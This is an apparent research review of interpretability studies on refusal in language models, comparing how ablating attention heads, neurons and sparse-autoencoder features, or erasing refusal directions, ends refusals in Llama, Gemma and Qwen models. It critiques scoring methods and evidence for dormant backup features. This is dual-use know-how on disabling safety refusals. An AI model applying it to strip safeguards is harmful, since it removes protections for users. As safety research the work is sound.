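Geneticists expect the same mutation to have different effects in different strains, as weakening Hsp90 did in flies. Language models differ in their architecture, pretraining data and safety training, so the effect of removing an attention head might depend just as much on the model.

Results from Llama-2 and Vicuna suggest that the model affects both how much a head matters and how much the choice of ablation matters. Flattening the top-ranked head raised harmful answers about two and a half times as much in Llama-2 as in Vicuna on JailbreakBench, and nearly five times as much on MaliciousInstruct. Near-zeroing one head had almost no effect in Llama-2 but raised harmful answers by 11 to 16 points in Vicuna. The models differed in these ways although they share a base model and their top-ranked heads overlap considerably.

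Heads that support refusal can also serve different functions in different models. Deng and colleagues identified such heads in Llama-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, then asked the models to judge whether requests were harmful. To separate recognising harm from refusing, they reversed the usual answers, so that the model had to accept a harmful request and decline a harmless one. Zeroing the heads reduced the share of harmful requests recognised from 89.0% to 51.5% in Llama-2 but left it at 97.1% in Qwen2.5-7B.

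The Llama-2 heads seem to help recognise harm, while the Qwen heads seem to help turn that recognition into a refusal. Amplifying the Qwen heads supports this interpretation, because the model then tended to refuse even when the reversed instructions called for acceptance, and its score fell to 44.6%.

None of this establishes how much of the difference between the Llama-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B results comes from the models rather than the ablation methods. Separating the two would require flattening every head in Qwen2.5-1.5B and zeroing every head in Llama-2 under the same test conditions. If flattening also had no effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, that would be good evidence of a real difference between the models.

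### Ranking the heads

In Llama-2, the same kind of ablation had very different effects depending on how the heads were chosen. Nearly zeroing the three heads that ranked highest across a whole set of requests raised the rate of harmful answers by 2 points on MaliciousInstruct and lowered it by 1 point on JailbreakBench. Nearly zeroing three heads chosen separately for each request raised the rate by 32 and 41 points, respectively.

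Different requests may depend on different heads, just as the missing-backup circuit has separate detectors. Removing a fixed set of three heads would then leave most refusals intact. Alternatively, for almost any reply, a search over 1,024 heads may find a few whose removal happens to disrupt it. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could remove the heads chosen for one request and test another request of the same kind.

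Kwon tested every head individually, so the way heads are ranked can't explain the single-head result. If removing a single head never ended a refusal, choosing the best head for each request would not have helped. But removing small groups of heads, chosen separately for each request, might still have an effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Scoring and test conditions

Scoring methods can misrepresent the effect of removing many heads. When Huang and colleagues removed 50 heads from Qwen-7B, none of its replies began with "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by", but 4% did at 100 heads, 36% at 150 and 46% at 200. A phrase list would count these replies as refusals and a harm classifier would count them as safe, so either method would make refusal appear to recover. The researchers interpret the replies as confusion, which is more plausible than a recovery of refusal.

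Scoring probably didn't create the large effect in Llama-2. Zhou and colleagues' list of refusal phrases includes "However" and "illegal", so they would have counted as refusals many harmful answers that came with a warning, making the effect look smaller. Some incoherent replies could still have passed their filters and counted as harmful, but the filters removed the most obvious cases.

The format of the request has more effect on how important a missing component seems. Zhou and colleagues ran their main tests in a plain question-and-answer layout without a system prompt. When they used Llama-2's official chat format and system prompt, the intact model gave no harmful answers, and flattening raised the share to somewhat more than 30%. That effect was still large, but about half the size of the effect in the main tests.

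### Self-repair

Self-repair could explain why removing a single head so often seems to have little effect. It is part of the explanation in the GPT-2 name circuit, and Yin, Leong and colleagues list it among the limitations of head ablation.

Compensation by later heads could also help explain why flattening and zeroing give different results, if those heads can compensate better for a missing signal than for a misleading one. But these studies don't test this for refusal. They mostly count refusals or harmful answers, which doesn't show whether later components replaced the removed head or the head contributed nothing. To tell, researchers would need to measure how much each later head writes along the refusal direction before and after the removal.

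## Silent features that matter only after others are removed

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, came closest to a double knockout of refusal. They removed groups of sparse autoencoder features from two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded which other features then switched on. Many of the refusals ended only when they removed features that were inactive on the request. They interpreted these features as fully dormant backups, whereas the backup heads in GPT-2 small already contribute a little in the intact model.

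The researchers used 861 harmful requests and a classifier that detects harmful answers, so gibberish did not count as a success. For each request, they started with the features whose vectors were closest to the refusal direction, then discarded those whose removal barely changed the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as refusals usually do. The remaining features can be called the core set.

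| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the core set, over all requests | 110 | 2,538 |
| Of these, silent on the requests concerned | 77 | 1,656 |
| Requests answered with the whole core set removed | about 603 (70%) | about 284 (33%) |
| Requests answered with only its active features removed | 372 (43%) | 103 (12%) |

The intact models answered few of the requests, apparently 71 for Llama and 4 for Gemma. Keeping the silent features while removing the others restored about 230 refusals in Llama and 180 in Gemma.

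### Why a silent feature has to switch on

The researchers zeroed each feature's unit and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. If $h$ is the original vector, $z_i$ the activity of feature $i$ and $d_i$ the vector it adds, removing a set $S$ gives

$$\tilde h = h-\sum_{i\in S} z_i\,d_i .$$

A silent feature has $z_i=0$, so removing it subtracts nothing. Removing only silent features therefore leaves every layer's input and the reply unchanged.

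Removing the active features changes what later layers receive, which can activate features that were silent in the normal run. Removing a feature that stays silent subtracts nothing, so it can't affect the outcome. Yet for hundreds of requests, the outcome depended on whether the experimenter also removed the features that had been silent in the normal run. At least some of these features must therefore have become active after the others were removed, which Prakash and colleagues call "the only plausible explanation".

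The researchers checked for activity only on the request, so a feature that is silent there, such as one for apologetic text, may still fire while the model writes its reply. Removing that feature alone could then end a refusal, even if removing other features had not switched it on. One step of the follow-up makes this harder to rule out. As described, it keeps only the requests on which removing the silent features alone had an effect, but removing features that are silent throughout can't have an effect. The description may just be loosely worded, and the researchers did record many of the features switching on before the reply began, so activity during the reply probably doesn't explain everything.

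The yeast formula gives the size of the interaction. Each model's score is the share of requests it doesn't answer, with the intact model's score taken as 1. In Llama, removing the active features leaves 0.57 and removing the silent ones leaves 1, so the expected score for removing both is 0.57. The actual score is 0.30, so $\varepsilon$ is about −0.27. In Gemma, $\varepsilon$ is 0.67 − 0.88 = −0.21. Both interactions are negative, like those between genes that compensate for each other's loss. Their sizes are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the features on the same requests they used to test them.

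### Features that depend on one another

The researchers next looked for active features that the core set had missed. They trained a factorization machine, a classifier that learns about pairs of features as well as single ones, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. If $x_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, its prediction is

$$\hat y = w_0+\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}(v_i\cdot v_j)\,x_i x_j ,$$

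where $w_i$ is the feature's own weight and $v_i$ is a short list of numbers that determines how it interacts with others. They then added the active features whose $v_i$ most resembled those of the core set, and tested how the added features and the core features affected each other.

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals ended by removing only the added features | 330 (89%) | 8 (3%) |
| Effect of that removal on active core features | 12% switched off, the rest 81% weaker | 3% switched off, the rest unchanged |
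| Effect of removing the core set on the added features | 10% switched off, activity 32% lower | all switched off |

The two percentages in the first row may not be comparable. The 330 refusals are 89% of the 372 requests on which removing the active core features had worked. The equivalent group in Gemma has 103 requests, and 8 refusals would be 8% of it, so the 3% must refer to some larger group. The models clearly differ whether Gemma's figure is 3% or 8%.

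In Llama, removing the added features also wiped out most of the activity in the core features, so the experiment disabled both groups at once, much as deleting one of two dependent paralogs disables both proteins. The 89% is therefore weak evidence of a second refusal mechanism. In Gemma, the added features instead depended on the core features to fire, and removing the added features did almost nothing, so they may be consequences of the refusal signal that contribute little to it.

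Neither pattern suggests that the added features are backups. A backup should keep working, or become stronger, when the features it backs up are removed, but the added features became weaker. The only candidates for backups are the silent features in the core set.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an earlier study of the same two models by an overlapping team, supports the idea of a chain. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues separated features for particular kinds of harm from features that seemed to produce refusal in general. Forcing the harm features to negative values lowered the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to random feature sets 100 times as large lowered it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

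### Random features and a linear probe

As a control, Prakash and colleagues removed equal numbers of random active features. This ended no refusals in Llama and 5 in Gemma, so the features they had selected matter more than typical ones.

The control matched only the number of features, though, and a few strongly active features can change a vector more than many weak ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used a stricter control in a study of tasks that a model learns from its prompt. Removing nine selected features cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were active about as strongly and as often left it at 93.6% on average.

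A more serious gap is that the random control counted refusals but not the silent features that switched on. If removing random features also switches on many silent ones, then this is a general response to disturbance and has little to do with refusal. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) ran this kind of control in a vision model, comparing the removal of whole blocks with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block had computed. It found that compensation depended on the content of the removed block. Nobody seems to have tried the equivalent for refusal features.

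The researchers also compared the factorization machine with a linear probe, a simpler classifier that gives each feature one weight and ignores pairs of features. Removing the features the probe weighted most heavily from Llama ended only 101 refusals. They concluded that refusal features interact in a "fundamentally non-linear manner".

This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. The factorization machine's features were chosen because they resembled features already known to affect refusal, an advantage the probe didn't have. A good classifier can also rely on features that the model itself doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) distinguishes the features that a probe reads from those that drive behaviour. Pairs of features may help a classifier recognise harmful requests, but this doesn't show how the model behaves without them. The figures for removing active features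 with and without the silent ones are much better evidence of an interaction.

### Activity at the first token

After the active core features were removed from Llama, 74% of the silent ones switched on at the formatting tokens that surround a request. About 97% of these, or roughly 72% of all the silent features, fired on the first token, which marks the start of every text.

The opening marker is an odd place for a backup refusal feature. It comes before the request and can't draw on later tokens, so its vector in the intact model is the same whatever the user asks. A feature that switches on there must be responding to the removal of other features at the same position, not to harm in the request.

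The first token could still matter for refusal. Later heads often attend to it heavily, and they may have adapted to its usual value, like the layers that rely on a constant output from the head in Nanda's example. Changing that value could then change the reply even if the first token contains no information about harm.

The first token's activations are also abnormally large. Yeo and colleagues excluded this token from their study for that reason and because they found it uninformative. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which includes both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, argues that such extreme values distort the features an autoencoder learns. This makes the Llama result look more like an artefact.

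The objection is weaker for Gemma, where the silent features switched on at a wide range of tokens. The first token was still the most common place, but it accounted for only 16% of the activity.

### Features labelled as punctuation or code

Many core features don't seem to be about harm. A language model labels each feature automatically by describing the texts that activate it most. Of Llama's 110 core features, 26 fall in the programming and punctuation groups, 14 in the groups for harm, violence, safety and sexual themes, and 59 in no group. These counts contradict Prakash and colleagues' statement that most of the features concern programming or punctuation. About 31% of Llama's silent features had labels related to punctuation or code.

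Automatic labels are a poor reason to dismiss a feature. A comment on *finding features causally upstream of refusal* describes a feature that fires mostly on harmless-looking tokens at the ends of phrases. The phrases tended to describe events leading to something terrible, so the feature may summarise what came before, but an automatic labeller could easily label it "punctuation".

Other ways of interpreting the features did no better. The researchers assigned each feature to a category of harm if it fired at all on requests from that category, then asked three people to choose categories based on the features' labels and example texts. The two methods agreed only 13.4% of the time. The first method's threshold was low, since 15 of 23 randomly chosen active features fired on requests from all five categories.

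### Relabelling what is left

A feature can also switch on without the model doing anything new. The autoencoder calculates the activity of feature $j$ from a weighted sum of the vector's entries, $e_j\cdot h$, and sets the activity to zero if the sum is too low. Removing feature $i$ changes that sum by $-z_i\,(e_j\cdot d_i)$. If $e_j\cdot d_i$ is negative, the sum goes up, which can switch feature $j$ on.

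Suppose feature $j$ needs a sum above 1 to switch on and currently has 0.7, so it is silent. Feature $i$ has an activity of 2, and $e_j\cdot d_i=-0.3$. Removing $i$ raises the sum for $j$ to 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, so $j$ switches on even though no head or neuron has compensated for the removal. In the refusal experiment, the autoencoder at the next layer reads a vector that the residual stream has carried forward mostly unchanged, so much the same thing can happen there.

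Training favors such negative weights in autoencoders because it rewards describing each vector with few features. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a feature for words starting with S that did not fire on "short" because a separate feature for "short" had taken over that information. If an experimenter removed the "short" feature and the general one then fired, the general feature would look like a dormant backup.

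Removing the silent features did end more refusals, so they matter even if they only relabel signal that the first removal left behind. But relabelling would change what they reveal about redundancy, because it would mean the first removal was incomplete. Suppose a model refuses when at least 3 units of signal lie along the refusal direction, and it normally has 10. Removing the active features subtracts 6 units and leaves 4, so the model still refuses. The next autoencoder describes those 4 units with features that used to be silent, and removing those features ends the refusal.

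After the first removal, a real backup would raise the signal again in later layers, while relabelling would leave it at 4. Prakash and colleagues did not report the signal in those layers. Their results fit an incomplete removal fairly well, because they chose the core features for being close to the refusal direction. Erasing that direction completely stops most refusals in both model families, without first having to find the silent features.

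### Unnatural states

The removal may also have put the models into states that never occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common interventions do this. Grant, Han and colleagues warn in the paper about "hidden pathways", which are silent on all natural inputs of a given kind but become active and affect behaviour under an intervention.

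Their example is a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One unit adds the first two numbers of its input, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 0 on all four natural inputs. For the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0), the sum is −1, so the output is 0. The experimenter then adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to turn this input into class A. The unit outputs 0.5 for the resulting vector, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now classifies the input as A entirely because of this unit, which plays no part in recognising any natural example of A.

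An experimenter who removed that unit would find that the intervention no longer worked, and might conclude that the unit was a dormant part of the network's mechanism for A. The silent refusal features could be similar to this unit.

Removing the features appears to have disrupted Llama broadly. Its average prediction loss on The Pile, a large collection of general text, rose from 2.46 to 3.35, while erasing the refusal direction left the loss at 2.46. A rise of 0.89 means that the model typically gives the correct next token only about 40% of its former probability. Prakash and colleagues understate this increase when they call the loss "slightly higher". Gemma's loss rose only from 3.40 to 3.55, so general damage is less likely to explain its results.

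### A different autoencoder, different features

The features an autoencoder finds depend on how it was trained, whereas a yeast deletion strain lacks the same gene in every laboratory. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data and changed only the random starting values. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each had 30% of their features in common. In a much smaller model, the figure was 42%.

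Those autoencoders read the output of MLP layers, while the refusal study's read the residual stream, so the 30% may not apply exactly. The overlap also depends on the autoencoder's size and design. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar problem in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens rebuilt the model's activity almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 29% of its features closely matched features in the other.

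The number of silent features therefore depends partly on the autoencoder. Another autoencoder might split the same signal among 20 silent features or 200, or describe it with features that were active from the start. The underlying signal could still be real. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that unstable features tend to fall within the same small regions of the model's activity from one training run to the next, as if each autoencoder described the same space with different axes.

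Repeating an experiment with a different autoencoder is a useful test of its effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) removes a feature in one autoencoder, removes its closest match in another, and compares the changes in an image model's output. It also tries combinations of features, because one autoencoder may split into several features what another represents as one. For refusal, this would mean repeating the whole removal procedure with a second autoencoder and checking whether silent features again make a difference on the same requests.

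### The case for real backups

The evidence for real backups is better in Gemma. Its silent features switched on across many tokens, and removing them raised the number of harmful answers from 103 to about 284, with little damage to general prediction.

The researchers also set silent features to high values at the first token while giving the models harmless requests. At lower values, Gemma's output described meditation as "potentially harmful". At higher values, it produced "Meditation is illegal and I will not answer your question." Llama mostly produced repetitive text, sometimes repeating the word "no". The Gemma result shows that these features can push the model towards refusal. That was likely, since the researchers had selected features whose vectors resemble the refusal direction, and adding that direction is already known to cause refusals. The result doesn't show that the features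 have this effect when the model loses its usual refusal features.

Some features do seem to play a real role when a model is disturbed. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrects itself after researchers push it off topic. A set of 26 features fired 4.4 times as strongly during off-topic text as in ordinary runs. Setting them to zero made the model attempt fewer corrections but barely affected its first responses. These features were already somewhat active before the disturbance, and the model corrected itself over a stretch of written text, so they are only loosely comparable to a dormant refusal backup.

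Other evidence suggests that strong backups are scarce. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* found that, in four models, 28% to 48% of the heads and MLP layers before the point of intervention could reproduce nearly all the effect of adding the refusal direction. The remaining components mostly failed to cause refusal when steered by themselves. But this experiment left the main components in place, and a backup might work only when they are missing.

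No independent group seems to have replicated the silent-feature result. Yeo and colleagues ended refusals in the same two models by forcing small sets of features to negative values. They did not intervene on the first token, which shows that an intervention can work without changing it. But forcing features to negative values could end refusals whether or not the models had dormant backup features.

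## Changed wording, changed category or lost refusal

Prakash and colleagues scored each request as answered or not. Ablated models often do something in between, such as dropping the apology and giving a warning, changing the subject, or starting an article and then turning it into a lecture. A geneticist would treat these as different phenotypes. Refusal can look fragile or highly redundant depending on which of them the experimenter counts as lost refusal.

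### Fifty neurons and 520 harmful requests

*Perturbation Probing* estimated how strongly each MLP neuron in Qwen3-4B influences the opening words of a refusal. It then set the top 50 of the model's 350,208 MLP neurons to zero, gave the model 520 harmful requests, and sorted the replies into stock refusals, warnings that gave no help, unclear replies and compliance.

After the ablation, 296 replies changed from a stock refusal to a warning. Another 96 became unclear, including some that opened like a story or an article. Only 3 counted as compliance, and all 3 contained disclaimers. The paper reports that 80% of replies changed, but these changes add up to 395, or 76%. Seven more became firmer refusals, which brings the total to 77%.

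| What counts as a lost refusal | Replies | Share of 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change away from the stock refusal | 395 | 76% |
| An unclear or compliant reply | 99 | 19% |
| A compliant reply | 3 | 0.6% |

Under the first rule, refusal depends heavily on 50 neurons that the rest of the model can't replace, but under the last rule, refusal hardly depends on them.

Scoring may also explain a contradiction within the paper. In a smaller test, ablating the top 50 neurons made the model comply with 12 of the 14 requests it had refused (86%), compared with 0.6% in the main test. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers scored the smaller test, but 86% is much closer to the share of replies that lost the stock refusal than to the share that gave harmful help.

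The examples suggest that the warnings were already part of the model's normal reply, so they don't require a backup component that switches on when the stock refusal fails. Asked for a hacking tutorial, the intact model said it was unable to assist and added that hacking into someone's computer is illegal and unethical. The ablated model left out the refusal and expanded on the warning.

The researchers describe the stock refusal as a thin layer of trained phrasing over sturdier safety behaviour from pretraining. Ablating 500 neurons didn't remove the warnings, which supports the claim of sturdier behaviour underneath. This result doesn't show whether the warnings have many backups or depend on a few components elsewhere, because the method ranks only MLP neurons.

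All seven firmer refusals concerned suicide. In the published example, the model's wording changed from "unable to provide information" to "cannot" provide it, and the label changed from unclear to refusal. Both replies decline the request, so the apparent improvement is largely a change of wording.

### Removing the neurons in pairs

The researchers also tested whether the neurons compensate for one another. Their score, $F$, is the average logit of words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the average logit of words that open a helpful answer, such as "Sure". If $\Delta F_i$ is the change from ablating neuron $i$ and $\Delta F_{ij}$ is the change from ablating $i$ and $j$ together, the interaction relative to the joint effect is

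$$\epsilon_{ij}=\frac{|\Delta F_{ij}-\Delta F_i-\Delta F_j|}{|\Delta F_{ij}|}.$$

They tested all 105 pairs among the 15 highest-ranked neurons. For pairs with measurable effects, the average interaction score was 0.022. If two neurons each lower $F$ by 1, an interaction of that size means that removing both lowers it by about 1.96 or 2.05 instead of 2. Because the score uses an absolute value, it can't distinguish mutual backup from a chain, though at this size neither would matter much.

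In Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.064 for neurons in the same layer and 0.259 for neurons in different layers. The gap makes sense because removing a neuron can only change the activity of neurons in later layers.

These results are good evidence against strong pairwise backup among the top neurons in Qwen3-4B. But the researchers chose neurons that already influenced the score in the intact model, which would exclude a dormant backup. The score also covers only two kinds of opening, apologies and agreements, so it leaves out a reply that withholds help but begins "Hacking into a network is illegal". Ablating all 50 neurons lowered $F$ by 56.6% on 200 new harmful requests, while ablating 50 random neurons changed it by 0.2%, but neither figure measures how many requests the model answered.

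Another test gave much larger interactions. The researchers chose a separate set of neurons for each of the first four tokens of a typical refusal, then removed the sets separately and together on 16 requests. In a Qwen model, the separate removals produced 6, 1, 1 and 0 compliant replies, so if the effects were additive, removing all four sets would produce at most 8. It produced 15, as if the remaining sets could compensate when only one was removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one of the sets alone produced 14 compliant replies, but removing all four produced only 1. The paper gives no scoring rule for this test either, and 15 out of 16 is hard to reconcile with 3 out of 520. Both patterns may reflect changes in the form of the replies more than in their content.

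### Refusals that become deflections

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, separated formal refusals from deflections, which avoid the request without openly declining it. They tested Gemma-2-9B on harmful requests and on prompts about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its hidden instructions. For each type, they chose 250 autoencoder features that were more active on those prompts than on ordinary questions, and zeroed them all at once. A judge model then labelled the replies to 20 prompts of each type.

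| Requests | Features removed | Formal refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful | Harm features | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| About the model | None | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| About the model | Self-reference features | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The shift towards deflection occurred mainly on questions about the model. When the model stopped formally refusing harmful requests, most of its changed replies were neither refusals nor deflections. Each row covers 20 requests, so one reply changes a rate by five percentage points, and the increase in deflection amounts to three replies.

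A phrase-based classifier that counted refusals and deflections together showed a larger drop, from 100% to 35% on questions about the model. The judge still classed 90% of those replies as refusals or deflections, so most of the apparent loss came from deflections in words that the classifier didn't recognise. The judge also rated how far the model complied on a scale from 0 to 5. That rating rose by only 0.20, which could easily be chance.

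The two sets of features had largely separate effects. By the phrase-based measure, removing the harm features cut the refusal rate for harmful requests to 55% but left the rate for questions about the model at 100%. Removing the self-reference features left the refusal rate for harmful requests at 95%, and removing random features changed neither rate. Khindkar and Povarova favour an explanation with two distinct circuits over one with two detectors feeding a shared refusal mechanism, partly because the two sets of features mattered at different depths.

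That conclusion seems too strong. The missing-backup circuit with separate fraud and weapons detectors would show the same separation, even though both detectors act through component A. In a late layer, removing harm features also made the model comply more with questions about itself, which could be because the two routes had merged by then.

The same study changed the wording of refusals without ending them. The researchers added the harm direction while the model answered ten questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but terms about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of equal size gave rates between 1.1 and 2.2. The list of terms included "I cannot provide", so part of the rise comes from more formulaic refusals rather than more talk of harm.

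### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to 11 sets of requests. Some requests were harmful, and others were incomplete, unanswerable or impossible for the model to fulfil. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two sets' refusal directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It reached 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes, and was close to zero between incomplete requests and mistaken refusals. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind had average cosines of about 0.96 or more, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between kinds.

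These directions affected the type of refusal more than its frequency. The researchers added each one while the models responded to 25 harmful requests. In Gemma, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals that all cited the model's limitations. The direction from incomplete requests mostly produced claims not to understand, and the general safety direction produced only safety refusals. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction from requests that treat the model as a person most often produced safety refusals.

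Three of the researchers labelled which of 450 replies were refusals, and they disagreed on about 11% of them. The disputed replies included requests for clarification and replies that stated a limitation and then offered partial help. The WildGuard classifier matched the human label on 96.3% of the undisputed replies and tended to count the disputed ones as refusals.

### Which direction removed 87% of refusals

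Erasing a direction derived from one kind of request usually did little to refusals overall. In Gemma, erasing any one of the 11 directions ended at most 14.1% of them. The pooled direction was better evidence for a shared component, because erasing it appeared to end most refusals in all three models. But the appendix lists the main table's figures for the pooled direction under other directions.

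| Direction erased | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| "Pooled" direction in the main table | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Pooled direction in the appendix, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |

Qwen's 87.1% is for a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests in a single safety dataset. The Llama and Gemma figures are for the best of five directions computed from specially selected requests of all kinds. The five averaged 65.5% in Llama and 78.9% in Gemma, so choosing the best one made only a modest difference.

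The evidence for a common component still holds after this correction, at least in Qwen. The direction from the safety dataset also ended 75.7% of Qwen's refusals of impossible, incomplete or otherwise unanswerable requests. It ended 53.3% of these refusals in Llama but only 25.0% in Gemma, so Gemma may depend more on separate components for them.

The correction also weakens the argument that poor transfer shows separate mechanisms. If a direction rarely ends refusals of its own kind of request, testing it on other kinds can't show whether they use the same mechanism. The general safety direction ended only 12.5% of Qwen's refusals, although it came from the same dataset as the direction that ended 87.1%. In Gemma, it ended 2.5% of refusals of safety-type requests.

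This conflicts with the text, where Joad and colleagues say that erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety-type refusals. In the appendix table supporting that claim, Gemma kept between 0% and 15% of its refusals in seven safety-related sets, and between 34% and 45% in the other four. The text and the main table must therefore describe different safety directions. The one in the text may plausibly be the direction from the safety dataset, since erasing that direction ended 95.7% of Gemma's safety-type refusals in the larger comparison. But it ended only a quarter of the other refusals in that comparison, compared with more than half in the appendix table. Different test requests might explain the gap, and Joad and colleagues don't identify the direction used in the text.

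### A shared core with specialised additions

Joad and colleagues propose that the kinds of refusal share a core and add features of their own. A simple example shows how this could produce their cosines. Let $c$ be the shared core and $a_1,\dots,a_{11}$ the additions for the 11 kinds, all perpendicular and of length 1. The directions for the first two kinds are $c+a_1$ and $c+a_2$, and the cosine between them is

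$$\frac{(c+a_1)\cdot(c+a_2)}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2}=\frac{1}{2}.$$

The expected cosine is therefore 0.5 if the core and the additions are equally strong. Suppose a request of the second kind produces the signal $c+a_2$. Erasing the first kind's direction removes only half the core signal, which might leave enough for the model to refuse. Averaging all 11 directions mostly cancels the additions, and erasing the average removes the core signal completely. However, each direction in this example would work perfectly on its own kind of request, which the general safety direction did not.

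The researchers looked for the core among Gemma's autoencoder features. For each of the 11 kinds of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that fired more often on refused requests than on harmless ones the model answered. They report that between 878 and 893 features per layer appear in all 11 lists. This cannot be right, because any feature in all 11 lists must also be shared by every pair of lists, and their own comparisons show that some pairs share only 787, 767 and 731 features in the three layers.

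An overlap of up to three quarters would still be large, but the length of the lists may inflate it. The autoencoder that Khindkar and Povarova used, from the same public collection, has about 91 active features per token. A list of 1,000 could therefore include many features that hardly distinguish refused requests from harmless ones. If those features are tied, a fixed rule for breaking ties would put the same ones in every list.

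The specialised additions are easier to interpret. Some features respond to requests for harassment, and others to requests to transcribe audio. But a language model wrote these descriptions, and it sometimes labelled the same feature as detecting missing attachments in one dataset and malware requests in another.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that stops refusing may still represent a request as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal. They compared its activity at the last token of the request with its activity at the last of the formatting tokens that follow.

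Zhao and colleagues focused on harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the request, the model's activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, so an answered harmful request resembled a refused harmful one. After the formatting tokens, they clustered by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. The researchers computed a direction at each point, and in Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1.

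Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal counts could not distinguish the two directions. The researchers instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

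The first result is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgment of harm. The second is harder to interpret because "No" is a typical refusal word. The refusal direction could have made the request seem somewhat more harmful while making "No" even more likely.

Zhao and colleagues also found that training models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal. This is closer to losing refusal than adding a direction is, though the training changes the weights rather than removing one component. Similarly, after an ablation, Qwen3-4B kept warning that the requested acts were illegal. But when Deng and colleagues removed heads that support refusal, Llama-2 became worse at recognizing harm, while Qwen2.5-7B's recognition was unchanged.

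*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation in a multilingual model. The signal that distinguished harmful requests was strongest in a middle layer. The change that accompanied refusal grew much larger in later layers and was nearly perpendicular to the harm signal throughout. As with the refusal directions, being perpendicular doesn't make the two independent.

Recognition and refusal may also differ in how much their parts overlap. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harm directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, and *harmfulness directions in olmo* also found related but distinct directions for different kinds of harm. A model could therefore resemble the missing-backup circuit, with many partly separate detectors of harm but one route to refusal. After an ablation, such a model could look fragile if scored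 on refusal even though it would look robust if scored on recognition.

### One component, several traits

Geneticists call it pleiotropy when one gene affects several traits. Mice with a damaged *Kit* gene can have white patches, anaemia and poor fertility, because the cells that give rise to pigment cells, blood, and eggs or sperm all need its protein. Suppose another gene could replace *Kit* in pigment cells only. A geneticist who scored coat colour would find a backup, but one who counted red blood cells would not. Growth conditions matter too, since many yeast deletions look harmless until the cells are under stress.

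*Perturbation Probing* describes a possible case of pleiotropy in Qwen3.5-2B. When users challenged the model's correct answers, it gave in on 36.7% of 30 questions. Ablating 20 neurons reduced this to zero. But ablating 10 neurons from the same circuit reduced the rate at which the model corrected users' false claims from 51.5% to zero, on a set of 200 claims.

The researchers think these neurons make the model question what has already been said. This helps when the user is wrong but hurts when the model was right. Doubling the activity of the 10 neurons raised the correction rate from 52% to 88%, which supports their role in correction.

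Even that role depends on how much of the reply the experimenter reads. When a user suggested that London was the capital of France, the ablated model agreed, then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. A score based on the first word would count this reply as a false belief, although the model gave the right answer.

A component can also be associated with several behaviours without any of them depending on it. In SmolLM3-3B, the researchers found 26 neurons that ranked highly for more than one of three behaviours: agreeing with users, using tools and writing code. Ablating all 26 changed none of the three. They concluded that the shared neurons are peripheral, but the experiment did not test whether other neurons had compensated for their loss.

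## Training refusal to survive the removal of parts

Most refusal experiments so far have removed parts from models after training. Training a model with parts missing lets its weights adjust to the loss, much as a mutant animal can adjust while it develops. If the model trained this way still refuses after a removal that ends refusal in the original, the architecture had room for a backup that the original lacked.

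This inference can fail in two ways. Training might only move refusal to other parts, so researchers need to search the trained model again for the parts that produce refusal before removing any. Extra safety training might also make a model more likely to refuse in general, so the fairest comparison is with a model that received the same training with all its parts in place.

### Dropping attention heads during training

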